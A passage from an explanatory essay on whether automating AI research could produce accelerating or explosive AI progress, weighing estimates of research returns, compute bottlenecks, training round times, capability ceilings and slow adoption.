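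The estimates vary partly because most of them rest on very little data. Stockfish has a detailed public record, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing on the subject. Even the rate was sometimes rough. For problem solvers, they derived a doubling every two years from the usual two-year doubling for chips and a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

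The number of researchers affects the estimate of r as much as the rate of improvement does. From the growth rates in the paper, the number of authors seems to have grown by 8 or 9 percent a year in both linear programming and problem solvers. Problem solvers improved about three times as fast, so their estimated r was about three times as high. In image recognition, the number of authors nearly doubled every year. Defining the field differently would change that growth rate and therefore r. For chess, one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrower group often grows much faster.

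An estimate of r can also fall above or below 1 depending on how it is calculated. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while the number of tests grew 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. This method works only if both have settled into steady exponential growth. Fitting Jones's equation to the whole record gives 0.83. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best, although chess programs may be a poor guide to AI research.

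The fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The derivation depends on the efficiency of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed amount of compute can support. The image-recognition figure measures training efficiency. Better training methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers the added capability is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

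Newer estimates have not narrowed the range much. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, with two of the three intervals including values below 1. These figures count only researchers, though compute was also growing quickly, so they may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a second calculation, based on figures for an AI company, that gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research. Labour has only the remaining third, so the effective returns to adding AI labour fall about threefold, to below 1.

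Other considerations point to a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and the possibility that one brilliant researcher can achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists two attempts to weigh all of these considerations. Davidson and Houlden estimated an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting upwards for gains in capability and downwards for limited compute. Eth and Davidson thought 0.5 to 2 was a reasonable range.

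Both ranges include 1, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. More data of the same kind would therefore help less than figures that only AI companies have, especially how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues list that split among the data they want companies to publish.

### Software, chips and factories

AI can also improve its own supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

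They put r at about 1 for software and well above 1 for chip technology. For chips, they start with an r of about 5 when all research inputs grow together. Thinking and design work makes up perhaps 60 percent of those inputs, which reduces r to 3 for AI labour alone. Better chips can run more AI researchers and also allow developers to train more capable ones, which doubles r to 6. They then lower it to about 4, because r falls as researchers use up the easier improvements. Chip production can reach an r of 1 without new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1.

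The r values of the loops add together. If AI labour doubles, software research produces r_software doublings of software efficiency, and chip research produces r_chips doublings of chip performance. The amount of AI labour is proportional to the product of software efficiency and chip performance, so the original doubling leads to r_software + r_chips further doublings. If this sum is above 1, growth accelerates.

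Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues put the probability of accelerating progress at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops. All three depend on how much greater intelligence helps with research, so if it helps little, they will all be weaker than expected. This shared dependence makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than they would be if the loops were independent.

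A high r for chips also does not make that loop fast. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds these connections into a model of the whole economy. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

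A simplified version shows why a little automation outside software has a large effect. If AI does a share f of the work in a field, and AI and people can replace each other to a moderate degree, that field contributes f · r to the sum instead of r. The table uses the rougher values of r above, 1 for software and 4 for chip technology, and leaves out the economic loop.

| Software research automated | Chip research automated | Sum | Result |
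|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | exactly at the threshold |
| 100% | 5% | 1.2 | acceleration |
| 50% | 10% | 0.9 | no lasting acceleration |
| 20% | 20% | 1.0 | exactly at the threshold |

Software alone is close to the threshold for a rising growth rate because its r is close to 1. Automating 5 percent of chip research has the same effect on the sum as raising software's r from 1 to 1.2.

In the economists' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this much automation, so it does not forecast a singularity within six years of today.

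### Before AI does all the work

By the same rule, partial automation lets software alone raise the growth rate only if f · r exceeds 1, so AI has to do more than 1/r of the work. That threshold is 83 percent for r = 1.2, 71 percent for r = 1.4 and 50 percent for r = 2. If r is below 1, no amount of automation is enough at fixed compute.

The growth rate can rise well before that point, because AI adds to research labour as it takes over more tasks. If automation raises effective labour tenfold in two years and s is 0.5, progress becomes up to about three times as fast. But if r is below 1, the growth rate falls again once there is nothing left to automate, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research labour no longer grows fast enough to compensate. A growth rate that rises during automation is therefore consistent with either lasting acceleration or a temporary burst.

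Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the difference by representing AI research as a network of causes and effects. One loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms, and its strength is the product of the strengths of its links. A second loop runs directly from past algorithmic progress to new progress and includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Acceleration sustains itself if, with all the loops added together, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1 percent.

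From existing data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a rising growth rate requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling research productivity takes about eight points at that rate, compared with five at 15 percent. Current feedback therefore seems too weak to make the growth rate rise, but it has been getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as rough. In the METR note, the two authors add that they find no overwhelming reason to expect an acceleration to fizzle out.

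Companies' own figures show automation advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was much lower, but rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If the 26 percent figure were the f in the simple rule, software alone would accelerate only if r were almost 4. But the figure is at best a rough stand-in for f, because the tasks a company hands to AI may not contribute to its progress in proportion to their share of the work.

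AI's research skills are also uneven. In some situations, AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, and they have found better solutions than experts to one problem in AI safety. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### What doubled progress implies

In November 2026, METR judged that capability progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra then concluded, for three reasons, that AI must be helping the company's researchers by a factor of about ten.

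First, researchers improve only algorithms, while effective compute also depends on training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to contribute half of the doublings in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If they contributed two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

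Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's researchers need more and more help from AI to maintain the new pace, so the multiple must be higher after several months than at the start. With this adjustment, Cotra estimates a multiple of about ten, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold from internal models.

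Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. If the gain then compounds, with faster researchers building AI that speeds them up further, AI reaches superintelligence within a year in Cotra's simplest extrapolation.

The figure of ten depends heavily on the second step. If labour had only a third of the weight in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's second calculation, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast would take 8 to 27 times as much labour. The staff reports provide some informal support for Cotra's weighting.

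The labour gain has to be so large because extra labour is assumed to have a limited effect on research, and this assumption also weakens the feedback loop. If half of research depends on compute for experiments, and that compute is fixed, doubling AI labour provides only half a doubling of research input. An r of 1.4 then becomes 0.7, which is below the threshold. A tenfold gain in labour still shows that AI has become very useful to researchers.

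A rough comparison with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold gives a similar result. Anthropic's internal capability index has recently risen by about 28 points a year. If AI's help went from nothing to a tenfold gain in labour productivity over those 28 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold of 15 percent a point would have required a 50-fold gain. Anthropic's index differs from the public one, though, and most of the improvement may have come with the latest models, in which case the current gain per point is above the 9 percent average.

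Davidson divides the loop into stages to explain why he finds METR's results stronger evidence for early automation than for lasting acceleration.

In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.

In the second stage, more labour produces more research. Davidson changes his mind less here. Progress doubled in speed although only labour had accelerated, which counts against the view that the scarcest input sets the pace. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, a possibility Davidson had always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in training runs too large for a fixed supply of compute.

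The third stage leads from more research back to more capable AI. Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had assumed, because part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without any increase in research effort. He notes that doubts about the first stage raise the estimate for the third, because if AI contributed little to the faster progress, ordinary research must have become more productive.

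Davidson's reading fits the evidence better than the simplest extrapolation does. Anthropic's progress sped up while its compute was still growing, but the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is about what would happen if compute stopped growing. The condition also depends on how much the next improvement will help, while a doubled pace shows how much AI has helped so far. Davidson thinks self-sustaining acceleration may or may not happen, and he is less confident of it than AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without it, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks society is not prepared for that.

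## Bottlenecks, delays and limits

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that more AI labour keeps producing more research. But experiments may run short of compute, people may still have to do some of the work, and training a model takes time however good its designers are. Growth that gets past these obstacles will still meet a ceiling somewhere, and the rest of the world may be slow to use what AI companies build. An obstacle that caps research at twice its old speed prevents a sudden transition, but a cap at a thousand times the old speed still allows one and only stops growth from becoming infinite, as it does in the equations.

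### Experiments need compute

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. A bicycle maker with ten frames and twenty wheels gains nothing from an eleventh frame. In AI research, labour and compute are substitutes if careful thought lets researchers get by with fewer or smaller experiments. They are complements if researchers need a lot of compute to test every idea.

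Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on compute C and labour L, a standard formula is

research input = (½ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of C · L. The table shows how many times larger the research input becomes if labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 0 |
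|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 32 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1, even infinite labour can raise research input only so far. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that growth can then explode only if past progress makes new ideas easier to find. They think this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

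They also tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company raises its compute per employee by σ percent. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

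Their second calculation allows for the growing size of the best models. A company that trains larger models may need larger experiments too, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of how much compute it had. Compute became cheaper, but the cost of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if they couldn't replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the two inputs are perfect complements.

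The choice between the two therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data are too limited to settle this. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year, both estimates of σ would be unchanged, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below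 the threshold.

METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views. Lorica reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly tenfold gain in labour. According to the table, a gain of that size would produce no speed-up if σ were near zero, and slightly less than a doubling if σ were 0.5. Values of 0.7 and 1 both roughly fit Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress became two to three times as fast, so the doubling can't show which of them is right. If σ is 1, more labour will keep raising the speed of research, but if it is 0.7, research can speed up only about twofold more before it stops responding to labour.

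Compute could also hold back research through the algorithms themselves, since many of the best ones pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it any further achieves nothing until T grows. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the record. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and with a fixed supply they would look for other kinds. Davidson counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as some evidence against the pessimistic reading.

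Researchers may also be able to get around the shortage of experiments by running smaller ones. If they could reliably predict the results of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same compute would support a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

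### Tasks that stay slow

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and one of those weeks goes to decisions only people can make. If AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes a week. Research becomes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the automated part will make it faster. Charles Jones calls such slow tasks weak links and sees them as a reason to expect even very capable AI to raise economic growth gradually.

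The same arithmetic applies inside an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary parts, each of which uses half the computation. If AI makes one part a thousand times as efficient, the whole method becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level code already runs the chips at 50 percent efficiency, it can improve at most twofold.

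The result would be what they call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI works through the parts it is good at, then slows again. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, such as in making a model less expensive to run, and least with designing new kinds of network. Data might also slow progress. It seems that developers can gain only once from better filtering of existing text, though AI may be able to help produce the exercises used in later training.

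In 2026, Davidson and co-authors responded to the weak-links argument by saying that the bottleneck need not hold back progress if automation advances fast enough. In the ten-week project, the speedup is limited to tenfold only while people must do a tenth of the work. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of research. A 1 percent rise in the level of technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Take the least favourable case, in which no task can make up for any other, and suppose that AI's own part of the work has become almost free. Research effort is then proportional to 1 divided by the human-only share, so it grows as A^μ. Put into Jones's equation, this changes the condition for a rising growth rate from r > 1 to

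r · μ > 1.

If r is 1.2, μ has to be at least 0.83, which means each doubling of the technology level must remove about 44 percent of the work that still needs people. A lower μ is enough if tasks can partly replace one another. Nobody has measured μ, and the model leaves out the supply of compute for experiments, so it addresses the labor bottleneck but not the chip bottleneck.

Some of the human work in research may never be automated. If that work is 1 percent of today's total, research can speed up at most about a hundredfold. Growth would then not reach a singularity, but research that takes a century at today's pace could take about a year.

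### Each round of improvement takes time

The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, AI has to finish designing, training or adjusting a system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

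Take the case p = 2, starting at a level of 1, with time measured in rounds and k equal to 1. In the continuous equation, the level becomes infinite after exactly one round. If the gain arrives only when the round is complete, the level at that point has merely doubled. The rule is now

A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n²,

which gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes six months, that is two and a half years of extraordinary growth. But the level is finite after every round, and only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. A singularity is therefore impossible if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, however large the gain from each one.

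Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose AIs do the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed makes the AIs work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 years in total.

Ord turns the contrast into a theorem with two separate conditions. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the gain it brings, there is a singularity exactly when

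T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit. The first 10 rounds take 2.9 years, the first 100 take 5.2 and the first 1,000 take 7.5. Even if each round multiplied capability by a million, there would be no singularity. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's case, capability becomes infinite at year 4 even if every round adds only a fixed amount.

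The doubling time isn't enough to tell which case applies, because it depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. In the series that ran from 1 to 3.3 million, the doubling time falls towards zero although every round lasts six months. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for later reinforcement learning.

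Some rounds already take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He thinks a round of any loop probably has a minimum length.

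The minimum round length mainly affects what happens instead of the singularity. The next table shows Solomonoff's series, in which each round doubles the level, with a minimum round length of one month or six months.

| Month | No minimum | Minimum of 1 month | Minimum of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
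| 54 | – | 4,096 | 32 |
| 60 | – | 262,144 | 64 |

A minimum round length of either six months or one month prevents capability from reaching infinity in a finite time. With a six-month minimum, growth settles at fourfold a year, slower than the recent growth of METR's time horizons. With a one-month minimum, it settles at about 4,000-fold a year, which would differ little from a singularity for anyone living through it.

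Ord considers it quite plausible that AI capability will grow in four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, the possible improvements run out and capability levels off. A super-exponential curve could fit the second phase well and still be useless for predicting the third, because the growth rate stops rising when the rounds stop getting shorter.

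### Does retraining block acceleration?

Training is the most obvious candidate for what sets a minimum time for each round of AI improvement. Developers usually have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from a better basic design, and the longest runs take months. If every round required such a run, progress could compound at most a few times a year.

Developers can partly choose how long a training run takes, though. Suppose a run takes four months and researchers double the efficiency of training. With the same chips, the developer can use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or train an equally capable one in two months. It can also split the gain evenly, shortening each run by a factor of √2 and raising its effective compute by the same factor. After ten doublings split this way, a run would take about four days and use 32 times the original effective compute.

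Davidson examined this objection in a 2025 article and concluded that retraining would slow an acceleration but not block it. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that keeps cutting the training time of its successors. Ord agrees that this could produce singular growth if it continued forever, but expects the training time to settle at some minimum. Developers can also improve a finished model without starting again, by giving it further training, better tools or more time to think. These methods help only while the underlying model has unused potential.

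The time needed to retrain models is therefore a strong argument against an explosion that starts from today's methods and takes days or weeks. It is a much weaker argument against one that takes a year or two, because that leaves time for several full training runs, each shorter than the last.

### Ceilings and S-curves

A hyperbola can be the first part of an S-curve, just as an exponential can. Adding a ceiling K to the case p = 2 gives

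dA/dt = kA² · (1 − A/K).

The table shows the year each curve reaches a given level. Each curve again starts at level 1 with a growth rate of about 10 percent a year.

| Level | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| 90 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| 900 | 10.0 | 10.1 | never |

At year 9, the uncapped curve is at 10, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is at about 9.8, and the one with the low ceiling is at about 8.2. A noisy measurement would hardly separate them, so data from the early years give almost no information about where the ceiling is. With the ceiling at 1,000, the level still rises from 10 to 900 in about 13 months. Even with the low ceiling, it rises from 10 to 90 in 16 months, after taking nine years to reach 10.

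An intelligence explosion need not end anywhere near the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest apply to any reasoner, since none can predict a chaotic system far ahead or win a game that its opponent can always win. Others are far lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall short of what another kind of algorithm could do on the same chip. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, such as skills that people can't put into words. Growth may also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

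The ceiling can also differ from one ability to another. Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not produce great skill at tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to programming, mathematics and similar work is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. That acceleration could still spread to other abilities if the AI discovered, for instance, a much better way for models to learn from few examples.

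### Thorstad's case against sustained hyperbolic growth

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued against it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad argues that claims of long-lasting, accelerating growth need unusually good evidence, and that their defenders have not supplied it. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, some part of the process usually becomes a bottleneck, and hardware runs into physical limits. He adds that large improvements in inputs often bring much smaller improvements in performance. For example, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings.

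The first two reasons are serious, but newer models of AI research already include them. The condition for acceleration, that r exceeds 1, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so nobody knows whether diminishing returns are strong enough to stop the acceleration. Physical limits put a ceiling on growth, but that ceiling may not be low.

Another problem with the argument from chess is that chess ratings are logarithmic, so steady rating gains can't by themselves show that the feedback is weak. The objection still matters if doubling effective compute brings much less than a doubling of useful research, because that would weaken the feedback loop however progress is measured.

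Thorstad is right to demand evidence, since population grew hyperbolically for centuries and then stopped, and no measure of AI has grown that way for even a few years. But he mainly argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are far more capable than people. A sudden transition requires much less than that, as the tables for rounds and ceilings show.

### Slow adoption

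AI capability could rise abruptly while its wider effects arrive slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly those effects arrive. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, since they expect capability to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. A hospital or court that could use a new system still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, train staff and change its procedures.

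The evidence so far supports them on the speed of adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. People can also refuse to accept new data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

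AI companies are a likely exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model for their own research long before a hospital can. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to weaken the software loop directly, but it could do so indirectly, since companies that sell less AI have less to spend on chips.

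Falling costs will probably shorten the delay. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Ordinary users could then afford to reproduce today's most expensive achievements, even if the best models stopped improving. Some delays would remain because cheaper computing doesn't change laws or professional rules.

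A delay can still end in a sudden transition. If capability gets far ahead of its use, a change in regulation or a few successful competitors could bring about several years of postponed change at once. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that regulators and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration. Slow institutions would then limit some of AI's effects but be less able to deal with the rest.

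### Which limits prevent a sudden transition

Rounds of improvement almost certainly have a minimum length and AI capability almost certainly has a ceiling, so a true singularity is very unlikely. A sudden transition is still possible unless rounds stay long or the ceiling is low. A compute bottleneck could prevent one if extra labour soon stopped speeding up research, and so could weak links if people remained necessary for a large share of the work. The doubling of progress at Anthropic makes the most severe versions of both unlikely, but milder versions could still limit growth to a few times its old speed. Slow adoption can keep the effects on the wider economy gradual, but it does much less to prevent a sudden rise in capability inside the companies that build AI.
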